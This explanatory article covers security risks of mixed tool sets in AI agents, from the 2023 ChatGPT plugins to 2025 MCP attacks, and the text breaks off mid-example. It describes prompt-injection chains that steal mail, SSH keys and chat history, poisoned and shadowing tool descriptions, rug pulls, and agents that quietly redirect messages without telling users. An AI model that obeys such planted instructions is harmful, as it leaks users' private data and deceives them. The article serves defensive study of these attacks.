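# Security and privacy threats from mixed tool sets in AI agents

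## Why one agent's tools carry different kinds of trust

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a user. The model only reads and writes text. To open a file, fetch a web page or send an email, it needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding program runs when the model calls them. The model receives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a list of the arguments it accepts. An agent's tool set is all the tools it can call in a session.

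An agent's tools often differ in who made them, where they run and what they can access. They may include a hobbyist's tool as well as those from the company behind the agent, and some may run on the user's laptop while others run in a data centre abroad. Some may hold the key to a mailbox, while others need no access rights. The model reads the output of all of them in one place, so text from one tool can steer how the model uses another, and data held by one tool can leak through another.

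Agents usually connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in November 2024. The problem predates MCP, and researchers had already attacked the chatbot plugins of 2023 in similar ways, but MCP made connecting tools more convenient. In a 2026 blog post on MCP tool annotations, the standard's maintainers wrote that users routinely combine tools from several sources in one session, so the risk is a property of the whole session, not of any single source.

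### One tool call from start to finish

An assistant might have four tools: a web reader, a file reader, a mail tool and a currency converter whose author the user knows nothing about. The user asks it to look up the price of a double room on a hotel's web page, convert the price to euros and mail the result to her sister.

The work begins before she types anything:

1. The host, which is the application that runs the model and holds the tool set, requests a list of the available tools. For the converter it receives a name such as `convert_currency`, a sentence about what the tool does, and a schema with three arguments: an amount, the currency to convert from and the currency to convert to.
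2. The host places these descriptions in the model's context, the running text that the model reads before it writes anything. The user's request goes into the same text.
3. The model picks a tool and writes out a call, consisting of the tool's name and a value for each argument. Here it starts with the web reader and the hotel's address.
4. The host executes the call by passing it to the program that provides the tool. That program returns a result or an error message.
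5. The host adds the result to the context. The model reads the context again and either writes another call or answers the user.

The hotel task takes three rounds, one each for the web reader, the converter and the mail tool. When the model writes the email in the third round, the full text of the hotel page is still in its context. The task doesn't use the file reader, but that tool's description is also in the context throughout, and the model could call it at any point.

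The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes MCP tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses and calls them based on its own reading of the situation. It recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, and that the host show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. The specification marks these recommendations SHOULD rather than MUST, so a host that skips them still conforms. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a first prompt has triggered a tool, the calls that follow may run with no user oversight.

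### Hosts, clients and servers

An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. The host connects to it through a client, a small connector inside the host. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates a separate client for each server, so an assistant with four tools from four servers runs four clients. The host controls which connections are permitted, handles the user's consent and combines what it receives from all the clients into one context. A server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers.

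Where a server runs greatly affects what it can do. A local server is a program on the user's own machine, and under the Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) the client can launch it as a subprocess. According to Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026), the server then runs under the user's identity and inherits the user's file system and process environment. The environment is a set of values that one program passes to another when starting it, and developers often keep passwords and access keys there. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) directs local servers of this type to take their credentials from the environment. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that hosts warn users about these privileges and start local servers in a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files and network, but hosts can ignore this advice too.

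A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the host reaches it over the web. It cannot open files on the user's disk. It receives the arguments the host sends and can access whatever data a token permits. A token is a string that represents a permission. For example, the user signs in to her mail provider once and approves a stated scope of access, and the host then attaches the token to each request.

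MCP makes authorization optional, and some remote servers require no token. In July 2026, Padilla, an independent researcher, tested 414 servers open to the public internet and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, the common standard for issuing such tokens. The test covered only public servers, so the figure can't be generalized to private servers inside companies. A server without OAuth may still check a simpler key, or it may have nothing worth protecting, as with a currency converter that looks up public exchange rates.

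### Four tools under four sets of conditions

The table fills in the example. It assumes that the host runs local servers without a sandbox.

| Tool | Who wrote it | Where it runs | Whose rights it uses | What it can read | Who can write what it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | The company that makes the host | Remote, on that company's machines | None of the user's; it visits pages anonymously | Public web pages | Anyone who can publish a page or comment on one |
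| File reader | An open-source project | Local | The user's own | Every file her account can open | The user, and anyone whose documents she has saved |
| Mail tool | Her mail provider | Remote, on the provider's machines | The user's, through a token for her mailbox | All her mail | Anyone who sends her an email |
| Currency converter | An unknown developer, through a public registry | Local | The user's own | By design an amount and two currency codes; in fact every file her account can open | Its author, and whoever runs the exchange-rate service behind it |

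Zhao and colleagues base their leading example on a host with web search, local file access and email all enabled, a mix they call a common configuration.

Using an agent with these four tools requires two kinds of trust, which users easily confuse. One is trust in the tool's author to write honest code that does what its description claims. The other is trust in the people who can write what the tool returns. The web reader comes from a reputable company and works as intended, but the text it returns may come from anybody, and the same is true of the mail tool. With the converter, the doubt is about the author, since few outsiders can influence an exchange rate. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, most hosts treat a user's decision to install a server as a sign that she trusts it, and draw no further distinctions.

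Combining tools also creates paths along which data can travel. The agent can pass anything one tool returns to another as an argument, so a set of *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of source and destination. Four tools make 12 such pairs and ten tools make 90. Most are harmless. For example, sending a public web page to the converter exposes nothing. But the file reader and the mail tool both return private data, and data can leave through the mail tool in a message, through the web reader in the address it requests, and through the converter in the arguments that reach its author's code. Five of the 12 pairs run from a private source to a different tool that can send data out: files to mail, files to web, files to converter, mail to web and mail to converter. These paths came with the tools without the user choosing them, and from May 2025 researchers built working leaks from such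 combinations.

Third, an agent inherits the permission boundaries of its tools. Each honest tool has a limit that protects the user. The file reader can open her tax return but cannot send it, and the mail tool can send messages but cannot read files on her disk. An agent with both tools can read the return and then send it, so it has the combined reach of its tools. Zhao and colleagues stress the same point from the attacker's side. Someone who plants text on a web page cannot make a web-fetching tool read private files, because the tool has no such function, but can reach those files if the model also has a file tool.

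### Why a shared context erases the differences

MCP's separation works as its designers intended on the connections between host and servers. The converter's server receives an amount and two currency codes, and its client has no connection to the mail provider. But the host merges everything into one context, where the user's request, four tool descriptions, a hotel page and an exchange rate form a single sequence of text. The model can use anything in that sequence to write arguments for any tool, so data that could never pass directly from one server to another can pass through the model.

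The distinctions in the table's columns are lost at this step. The host knows which client delivered which text and can mark where a tool's result begins and ends. Developers also train models to give the user's words more weight than the contents of a web page. These measures help, but training does not enforce that priority. The protocol's maintainers concede that language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a page, an email or a calendar entry. Padilla traces several classes of vulnerability to the way the model reads tool descriptions and the contents of outside resources as trusted context, then writes the arguments that make programs run.

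A tool's name may not show which server it comes from. Names must be unique only within a server, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that hosts distinguish such tools, for instance by adding a prefix for each server. It warns against relying on the name a server gives itself, since another server may use the same one.

A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made agents rely even more on the context. According to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the new version drops the opening handshake and the session, so each request carries its own version number, client identity and list of capabilities. A server that needs continuity between calls, such as for a shopping basket, can return an identifier as ordinary text, which the model copies into the next call. If the server has no login, anyone who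 presents that identifier gets the basket. A modern agent's context may therefore hold working credentials alongside text written by strangers.

Labels on tools cannot fully restore what the context loses. Since March 2025, MCP has had optional labels that let a server declare that a tool only reads, that it may destroy data, that a repeated call does no further harm, or that it deals with the outside world. A tool without any labels counts as risky by default. But a server's labels can be false, and many honest servers ship without them. Even accurate labels describe each tool separately, while the risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. The maintainers give the example of a tool for searching email, which is neither safe nor dangerous on its own.

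### Injection, confused deputies and least privilege

Suppose someone has left a comment at the bottom of the hotel's page asking AI assistants to find the user's latest bank statement and mail it to a certain address. The web reader returns the whole page, including the comment, and the model treats the comment as part of its task. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the model reads while working, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. It is called indirect because the attacker doesn't type into the chat himself. He never touches the user's machine, and the user sees nothing unusual in her own request.

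The assistant then becomes a confused deputy, a program with legitimate rights that is led to use them for someone who lacks them. The commenter has no access to the user's files or mailbox, but the assistant has access to both. It opens the statement as a program running on the user's own account, and it sends the mail with a valid token and a well-formed request. Every access check passes because the checks verify only that the caller holds the right, not on whose behalf it acts. Zhao and colleagues describe the hijacked model in these terms, and they say one root cause is that nothing isolates the text in the context from the tools the model calls next.

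The Model Context Protocol's official security guidance uses the term "confused deputy" in a narrower sense. The deputy is a proxy server that connects many clients to an outside service under one fixed identity. When a user approves that identity, a cookie in her browser records her consent. An attacker can then send her a crafted link that uses the cookie to skip the consent screen and gain access in her name. The attack doesn't require a model to misinterpret anything, and the remedy is to ask for consent separately for each client.

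Least privilege is the principle that each component should have only the rights its present task needs. The converter is the clearest violation, because it needs only three values and one exchange-rate service but has free access to the user's files. The agent as a whole also violates the principle, because it has a file reader that the hotel task doesn't need. Zhao and colleagues identify the absence of least privilege as the second root cause and write that MCP offers no fine-grained way to limit what a tool may do once the model calls it. The current specification does let a server show each caller only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, but those permissions are tied to the account and don't narrow to fit the current task.

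In the example, strict least privilege would limit the damage a confused deputy can do, but it would not stop the deputy from being misled. If the host withdrew the file reader for this task and confined the converter to a sandbox, the bank statement on the disk would be out of reach. But the hotel task does need the web reader and the mail tool. If the mail tool's token allows reading as well as sending, instructions in a comment on the hotel page could still lead the assistant to leak the contents of the mailbox. A send-only token would prevent that, though the assistant could still send unwanted messages in the user's name.

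### How varied the supply of tools has become

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) reports the largest count of agent tools so far. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. He removed duplicates, servers with no stars from other users, and entries that a language model judged not to be real MCP servers, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. He estimates that about 4,900 public tools existed in January 2025, so the number grew about 36-fold in 13 months.

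The same language model then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. To check the model's labels, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein used monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, the standard package registries for JavaScript and Python, as a rough measure of use. He could match downloads to 3,854 of the servers.

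Action tools rose from 27% of this measured use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They make up only 36% of the tools on offer, so developers download them disproportionately often. Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. The shift toward action tools makes planted instructions more dangerous in a mixed tool set, because they can do a good deal more in an agent that can click, write and pay than in one that only reads. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

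Stein measures use by downloads, which show that somebody installed a server but not whether an agent ever called its tools. He also counts one installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a popular browser server with many separate tools for clicking and typing weighs heavily in the total even if the agent only reads pages with it. The data leave out remote servers that need no download and the ready-made connectors inside chat products. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers try out, not what companies run every day. The exact level of 65% therefore deserves less confidence than the direction of the trend, which looks solid. Among servers from registered companies, the share of action tools grew even more, from 21% to 71%.

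The study found that registered companies such as PayPal and GitHub publish under 5% of the tools, but their servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Users could therefore at least look up the maker for most downloads, but not for a large minority.

Stein also found that the share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. He looked for traces in the first month of each project's history, such as a coding agent credited as co-author or a configuration file for one. A single trace was enough, so the category includes servers that an agent wrote outright and servers where it fixed a line or two. The method misses any help that left no trace, and Stein regards his figures as an undercount. The traces also don't show whether a person reviewed the code, which is what the user of an unknown converter would most like to know.

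Stein's data show what is available but not which servers people install together. However, 84% of servers hold tools from only one domain of work, which suggests that mixing is hard to avoid. Someone who wants a single assistant for code, accounts and correspondence will usually have to combine several servers, each with its own author and its own rights.

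## Plugins and tool calling, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services through plugins on 23 March 2023. Each plugin consisted of a web service, run on the developer's own server, and two text files. One was a manifest with separate descriptions for the user and the model, and the other specified the functions the model could call. In today's terms, a plugin was a bundle of tools and ChatGPT was the host. Twelve partners, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier, built the first plugins.

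### The safeguards at launch

According to OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), testers acting as attackers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent emails and misuse the information they received. OpenAI responded by releasing plugins slowly to people on a waiting list and limiting the two plugins it hosted itself. Its web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its code interpreter had no internet access.

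For plugins from other companies, OpenAI relied mostly on store review and user consent. Users chose which plugins to enable at the start of a conversation. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reports that, to be listed in the store, a plugin had to encrypt its traffic, ask for confirmation before any request that might change the user's data, and require a login if it acted on the user's behalf. OpenAI also said it would remove plugins that changed after approval.

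ChatGPT's plugin store worked much like a phone app store, but phone apps mostly run separately from one another. ChatGPT put the documentation and output of every enabled plugin into a single conversation. A user who enabled a web reader and a mail plugin approved each one separately, but was never asked whether text from the web reader could direct the mail plugin.

Plugin review was also limited. Plugins ran on their developers' servers, where the code could change without OpenAI seeing it. Iqbal and colleagues report that one reviewer handled all published plugins.

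### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) had already described the central problem in February 2023 and introduced the term indirect prompt injection for it. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. On 1 March, three weeks before plugins appeared, Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about language models, linked to Greshake and colleagues' attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

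In that attack, the researchers hid instructions in the code of a web page and opened it in Microsoft's browser, where the Bing Chat sidebar could read it. The chatbot began asking personal questions. It learned that the user was a journalist, got him to give a name, and offered him a link containing the name in scrambled form. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker. The researchers had only instructed the model to be persuasive without raising suspicion, and it came up with the approach itself. Bing's filters also blocked certain prompts when a user typed them, but not when they were in a web page.

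Greshake and colleagues also built a mock assistant that comes closer to a mixed tool set. It ran on OpenAI models and could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and save notes. In one test, an incoming email told the assistant to look through the address book and forward the same message to the people in it. The email was a worm (a program that spreads itself from one victim to the next) written in plain English. It could spread only because the assistant could read email, look up contacts and send email.

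In another test, the assistant used the notes tool to save part of the planted instructions, and the researchers then reset the session. The assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation. It then read its note and was compromised again.

These experiments show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work. The researchers measured no success rates, their mock tools returned prepared content, and they had no access to ChatGPT's plugins. They reported that their attack texts often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show this. The attack was much weaker against GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, and its effect dropped sharply in larger programs.

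### One plugin sets off another

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, tried the same idea on real plugins, starting with harmless pranks. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, he added instructions to the transcript of one of his own videos, and when he asked ChatGPT for a summary, it told a joke and called itself a genie. In a post also titled *ChatGPT Plugins*, he showed a web page that made ChatGPT call the Expedia plugin and search for flights that the user had not requested.

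The serious demonstration came in May 2023, the month in which, according to EDRM, a professional group for electronic legal discovery, OpenAI began releasing plugins to the public. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* lays out the chain:

1. The attacker places instructions on a web page. He does not have to own the page, because control over any text on it is enough.
2. The user has ChatGPT open the page through WebPilot, a browsing plugin.
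3. WebPilot returns the page's text, and the model starts following the instructions in it.
4. The model calls the Zapier plugin, which has the user's permission to read her mailbox, and fetches her latest email.
5. It summarises the email in 20 words and appends the summary to a web address on the attacker's server.
6. It calls WebPilot again to open that address, and the request itself delivers the summary.

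Neither plugin malfunctioned, and Rehberger described ChatGPT as the confused deputy. OpenAI had restricted its own browser to fetching pages, but the last step shows that a tool with this restriction can still leak data in the addresses it requests. OpenAI had acknowledged at launch that the restriction reduced the risk without removing it.

Rehberger called the attack cross plugin request forgery, after a browser attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests under their login. The browser attack is mainly a danger for requests that change something. As he noted in Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, an attacker using the plugin version could also profit from requests that only read data, because ChatGPT could pass on the results.

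Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. Without the login requirement, the attacker could have instructed ChatGPT to follow the confirmation link itself. OpenAI announced that it would reject plugins that acted without confirmation, but Rehberger doubted that it was enforcing this. In Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth and so probably acted on a user's behalf or held personal data. He sampled "a few" and found more that were vulnerable to the attack, but he doesn't give the sample size, so the share of vulnerable plugins can't be estimated from the post.

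One plugin, Chat with Code, managed repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store code. Rehberger demonstrated a web page that made ChatGPT turn all of a user's private repositories public. By his account, he had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times, with little response. A Reddit user later reported that ChatGPT had posted an issue on GitHub "by itself", apparently by accident, while Chat with Code and a link-reading plugin were both enabled. The story reached the front page of a popular technology forum, and Embrace the Red records that OpenAI withdrew Chat with Code hours later because it did not ask for confirmation. If this was an accident, an agent with write access can take unwanted actions even when nobody is attacking it.

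ChatGPT could also leak data when a user had enabled only plugins that read data, because it automatically loaded images in its answers. Planted instructions could make the model write an image address containing the chat history, and loading the image sent that history to the attacker's server. Rehberger reported this on 9 April 2023, and *ChatGPT Plugins* recounts that OpenAI replied that it was a feature. In December OpenAI introduced a check on image addresses, which Willison (2023) called "a half-baked solution", partly because the iPhone app did not have it yet.

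### Users, plugins and the platform as attackers

Rehberger's examples were individual cases, but Iqbal and colleagues wanted to list everything that could go wrong, including attacks nobody had tried. They considered what the user, the plugin and the platform (ChatGPT) could each do, and how each might use those abilities against another. To check the list against real plugins, they read the manifests and specifications of 268 of them between June and July 2023, installed the ones that looked risky, and revised the list as they went.

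| Between | Attacker's goal, with the number of plugins capable of it |
|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's machine (2) or accounts (27); collect her data (35); manipulate her (37); refuse service (2). In the other direction, a user could overload a plugin (1) |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the chat session (6); corrupt the model's future training data (1). In the other direction, the platform could divert or invent a plugin's answers (1) |
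| Plugin and plugin | Capture requests meant for another plugin (12); capture all requests on a topic (14); influence what another plugin receives (2) |

The numbers cover plugins whose design would have allowed the behaviour. The researchers mounted no attacks, and they stress that bugs or careless design could explain what they saw. ChatSSHPlug, for example, asked users for the password or private key to their servers. It needed some form of access to work, but a dishonest operator, or an attacker who broke into the operator's systems, could have taken over the servers.

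Another plugin, PDF Exporter, received the contents of the conversations it turned into documents, including login details in the researchers' test. The researchers also found two plugins named Upskillr with the same code but different operators. One operator's website matched the plugin's purpose, while the other's server did not respond.

Consent for each plugin worked poorly even when a plugin was designed to limit the data it collected. The description for Magic, an assistant service, included a note that ChatGPT did not need to ask for names or email addresses. The researchers gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health problems before mentioning any travel plans. When ChatGPT later contacted Magic to arrange the trip, it sent all of those details.

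Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI concluded that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. That conclusion may be defensible if "the platform" means OpenAI's own servers, but it leaves out users, as the researchers told OpenAI.

### Attacks that need more than one plugin

Most attacks between a plugin and a user need only one plugin. For example, a plugin that requests a server password is just as dangerous when the user has enabled no others. Attacks between plugins, however, depend on the model choosing among several tools or passing material from one to another.

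ChatGPT chose between competing plugins based on how their descriptions were worded. The description of Expedia's plugin included an instruction to "ALWAYS" use Expedia for "ANY" travel question. When Iqbal and colleagues enabled it alongside two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, and asked about travel, ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which service they preferred. In another test, they enabled Tira, a beauty shop's plugin, and Jio, a third-party plugin that could also buy from that shop. They asked specifically for Tira, but ChatGPT sent the request to Jio. They call such behaviour squatting. The immediate harm is commercial, but the plugin that receives the request also receives the user's data.

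Squatting can occur without a rival plugin. ChatGPT sent Amazon-related requests to Lexi Shopper, a plugin whose description mentioned Amazon, even when the user had asked ChatGPT not to use any third-party service.

Influencing what another plugin receives does require at least two plugins. Suppose a user asks for a flight and a hotel in one message. The flight plugin responds first, and the model uses its response to write the request to the hotel plugin. A malicious flight plugin could insert false dates or instructions. The researchers counted two plugins with this capability but, unlike for squatting, gave no worked example.

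AMZPRO, which helped sellers write product descriptions for Amazon, falls between the two groups. Its description included an instruction that ChatGPT always reply in English. The researchers enabled the plugin but didn't use it, then asked a question in Urdu, and ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session. In the framework, this is an attack on the platform, and it requires only one plugin. But because the instruction applied to the whole session, it could also have affected how ChatGPT used other plugins. The effect here was harmless, but a hostile author could have used the same channel to cause harm.

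The framework has no separate category for the attacker in Rehberger's email theft, who could write on a web page but was neither a user nor a plugin developer. Iqbal and colleagues assume that an outsider could compromise a party and take over its role, and they mention that a plugin's response may point the model to a page with malicious instructions. But nobody compromised WebPilot, which passed on the page as it was meant to. Anyone who uses the framework to check a tool set should therefore add, as possible attackers, the people who write what the tools return.

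OpenAI later replaced plugins with Actions inside custom versions of ChatGPT. Researchers have studied the data these Actions collect. OpenAI has since brought back the name "plugin" for packages that may include MCP servers. Its current *Plugin guidelines* forbid descriptions that tell the model to prefer one plugin over others and tools that instruct the model to call another plugin. As written, these rules prohibit the Expedia wording, but they don't cover a web page containing the same request, because page authors don't submit their text for review.

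### Sign-in flaws in 2024

Plugins could also expose private data even when the model made no mistake. In 2024, Salt Labs, the research team at Salt Security, disclosed three flaws in how plugins handled logins and permissions.

The most serious flaw affected AskTheCode, a plugin for asking questions about GitHub repositories. SC Media's *ChatGPT 0-click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos* describes how an attacker could obtain a victim's access token through PluginLab, a service for building plugins. PluginLab identified each user by a member ID, and a request containing that ID could return a token for the user's account. The attacker could then use the token in their own ChatGPT to list the victim's private repositories and read the files in them.

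According to SC Media, the member ID was the SHA-1 hash of the user's email address. A hash function turns text into a fixed-length string, and the same text always gives the same string, so anyone who knew the address could compute the ID. PluginLab also had an endpoint that returned the ID for a given email address. The victim did not have to click on anything.

The other two flaws required a click from the victim. One was in ChatGPT's own procedure for installing plugins, which sent users to the plugin's website for an approval code, according to Hackread's *ChatGPT Plugins Exposed to Critical Vulnerabilities, Risked User Data*. An attacker could create a plugin, obtain an approval code for it, and get a victim to open a link containing that code, which exposed the victim's personal data.

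These are ordinary web security mistakes. They matter for mixed tool sets because users who approved AskTheCode also depended on PluginLab to handle tokens safely, and few of them would have known that PluginLab was involved. The confirmation steps that OpenAI required after Rehberger's reports could not have helped, because the attacker was working in his own chat and would have confirmed his own requests.

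### From demonstrations to benchmarks

By 2024 there was little doubt that indirect prompt injection could work, but no standard way to compare models' vulnerability to it. Two benchmarks, InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) and AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024), were designed to provide one.

InjecAgent gives a model a user's request and a prepared result from the tool needed to fulfill it. The result contains an attacker's instruction that requires a different tool. For example, the user asks for product reviews, and one review contains an instruction to unlock the user's front door. Some attacks aim to cause direct harm like this. Others aim to steal data through two calls, one to fetch private information and another to send it to the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the model makes the calls the attacker wants.

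AgentDojo tests agents in simulated environments instead of giving them single prepared results. The agent works in a mock office, bank, travel service or team chat, and its calls change the state of that environment. Each user task and each attacker goal has its own check, so the benchmark can record whether the agent completed one, both or neither. A low attack success rate means little without the rate at which the agent completes user tasks, because an agent that fails at everything also fails to carry out attacks.

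Scores from 2024 apply only to the models and attack texts tested that year. Vendors have since replaced those models. A newer model may score lower because it resists injection better, or only because it recognises familiar attack wording. A fixed set of attacks cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it does not test whether an attacker could succeed by repeatedly rewriting the text.

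### Hostile tools and large tool sets

By the end of 2024, researchers had shown that text returned by one tool could make a commercial assistant use another tool with the user's full rights, even though both tools worked as designed. The cause, a failure to keep instructions separate from content, still exists. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "instruction boundary collapse". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists the "cross-tool confused deputy" among typical weaknesses of agents.

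Almost none of the tools in this research were malicious. Greshake and Rehberger attacked through emails and web pages, and both benchmarks put the attacker's text in the results of legitimate tools. Iqbal and colleagues considered submitting a deliberately misbehaving plugin to OpenAI's store, but decided against it because real users might have installed the plugin. That was probably the right decision, but it meant that their study could not show whether OpenAI's review would stop a developer who set out to deceive it.

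Large tool sets also got little attention. The 268 plugins in the store could form 71,556 ordered pairs, but Iqbal and colleagues describe testing combinations of only two or three plugins. Their examples suggest that conflicts are easy to find, since two shopping plugins were enough to send a request to the wrong company. The examples do not show whether the risk grows in proportion to the number of tools or faster.

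In 2023, OpenAI said it would remove a plugin that changed after approval. Review has since become more automated. According to OpenAI's current developer instructions, *Upload and submit your plugin*, ChatGPT automatically detects changes to a published plugin's MCP server, and eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks. Those checks have to catch an author who submits a harmless tool and later makes it malicious.

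## Attacks through tool descriptions, from April 2025

The plugins of 2023 reached users through OpenAI's store, where a reviewer had looked at each one at least once. MCP required no store, so any developer could publish a server, and any user could connect it to any host that supported the protocol. The host then copied the server's tool descriptions into the model's context, even if nobody had read them.

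Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, published *MCP Security Notification* (2025) on 1 April 2025, less than five months after MCP's release. It described three attacks that a hostile author could carry out through a tool's description: tool poisoning, tool shadowing and the rug pull. They work because the model receives the whole description, while the user typically sees a simplified version.

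### Tool poisoning

In tool poisoning, the attacker places instructions for the model in a tool's description or argument list. Invariant's example was an addition tool that took two numbers and a text note as arguments. Its description began with a plain sentence about addition, followed by instructions for the model to open two files and copy their contents into the note. One was a configuration file in which Cursor, a popular coding agent, typically stores the credentials for a user's MCP servers. The other was the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. According to the description, the tool would not work otherwise. The model was also supposed to keep the user occupied by explaining how addition works.

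Cursor's agent read both files and sent them after asking the user to approve the call. But the approval dialog showed little more than the tool's name, and even the expanded view left out the key.

An attacker who controls an unsandboxed local server has little need to poison a tool description, because the server can already open the same files. Poisoning matters more when the server is remote or sandboxed, because the attacker then needs the agent's file tool to reach the disk. Willison completed the example by adding a line that sends the note to an outside address before the tool returns the sum.

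A poisoned description can also stay inactive for a long time. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that instructs the model to forward the whole conversation as soon as the user types a certain phrase, such as "thank you". An attacker could instead use a trigger such as the typical pattern of an access key or a financial identifier, to collect only conversations likely to contain valuable data.

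### Shadowing, or harm from a tool the agent never calls

The addition tool could steal the files only if the agent called it, because the agent passed the data in the tool's arguments. With tool shadowing, the agent does not need to call the shadowing tool, because that tool's description changes how the model uses a different tool.

For this experiment, Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and a malicious server with another addition tool. The addition tool's description contained instructions to send all email to a certain address, supposedly because of a technical problem with forwarding, and not to tell the user. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address instead and did not mention the change to the user.

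The attack worked without the malicious tool ever running, because the tool's description was already in the agent's context and the rule in it applied to everything the agent did. It did not breach the separation between MCP servers, since the malicious server neither contacted the mail server nor received any of its data. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have prevented it.

Software that looks for planted instructions in tool results can miss this attack, because the instructions arrive before any tool returns a result. *Think Twice Before You Act*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested several existing defences against prompt injection and found that they worked poorly against tool descriptions that target other tools.

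### The rug pull and the WhatsApp demonstration

In a rug pull, an attacker changes a tool's description or behaviour after the user has approved the server, so reading every description beforehand does not prevent the attack. Attackers had long done something similar with Python packages, uploading a harmless version first and adding malicious code later.

A week after its first post, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a rug pull with shadowing. The agent had access to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and to a malicious server with one tool. The attack proceeded as follows:

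1. On its first launch, the malicious server offers a tool that returns a random fact of the day. The user reads the description and approves it.
2. On its second launch, the server supplies a new description for the same tool. Some hosts show descriptions at installation, but they do not notify the user of later changes.
3. The new description tells the model to send all WhatsApp messages to a certain phone number and to include the user's recent chats, supposedly as proof of identity.
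4. The user asks the agent to send a message. The model writes a call to the trusted WhatsApp tool, with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chat history in the text.
5. The host asks the user to confirm. The dialog shows a phone number and the word "Hi". The chat history comes after a long run of spaces, so it is visible only to someone who scrolls to the right, and Cursor's interface often hides the scrollbar.

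WhatsApp's encryption offered no protection, because the attacker was the recipient. The attacker used the tool description to request chats that the agent had already listed in that session. If the agent had only sent messages, the attack would have exposed much less.

The table compares the three attacks as Invariant demonstrated them.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the user sees | What the model receives | Must the agent call the attacker's tool? |
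|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | One tool's description, and the code that receives its arguments | A harmless name and shortened arguments | The full description, including the instructions | Yes, because the stolen data travel in its arguments |
| Tool shadowing | One tool's description | Only calls to trusted tools | The trusted tool's description and a false rule about how to use it | No |
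| Rug pull | One tool's description, and when it changes | The harmless text she approved | The replacement text | No, if the new description shadows another tool |

Two days later, Invariant added a version that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the victim a WhatsApp message containing planted instructions, which the agent read when it listed the chats. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection. It worked, but Invariant found it somewhat harder than attacking through a tool description and had to start the message with text that imitated the end of a WhatsApp record. Invariant suggested that developers may train models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, and that results may be less prominent in the context.

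These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible with the hosts of April 2025. Invariant does not report how many attempts it made, and both posts promote the company's own products. The addition tool has since become a standard test. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) uses nearly the same instructions in the first of its four poisoning attacks on MCP hosts.

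### Tools that insert themselves into a task

Anyone who reads a shadowing description in full will probably notice that an addition tool has no reason to deal with email. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is much harder to spot, because the malicious tool offers a plausible service and often performs it. In this attack, called cross-tool harvesting and polluting, the tool gets the agent to call it alongside another tool, then collects or falsifies the other tool's data.

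The attack targets the agent's control flow, the order in which the agent calls its tools during a task. The model determines this order from the tools' descriptions rather than following one that a programmer fixed in advance, so an attacker can get a tool into the sequence by describing it as useful to another tool that the task needs.

Li and colleagues' main example involves a genuine tool for searching YouTube. It requires its input as a comma-separated list, with the search terms first and the maximum number of results second. The malicious tool claims to prepare such lists:

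1. The user asks for videos about a presidential candidate.
2. The model reads that the search tool needs a list and that another tool can make one, so it calls the malicious tool first.
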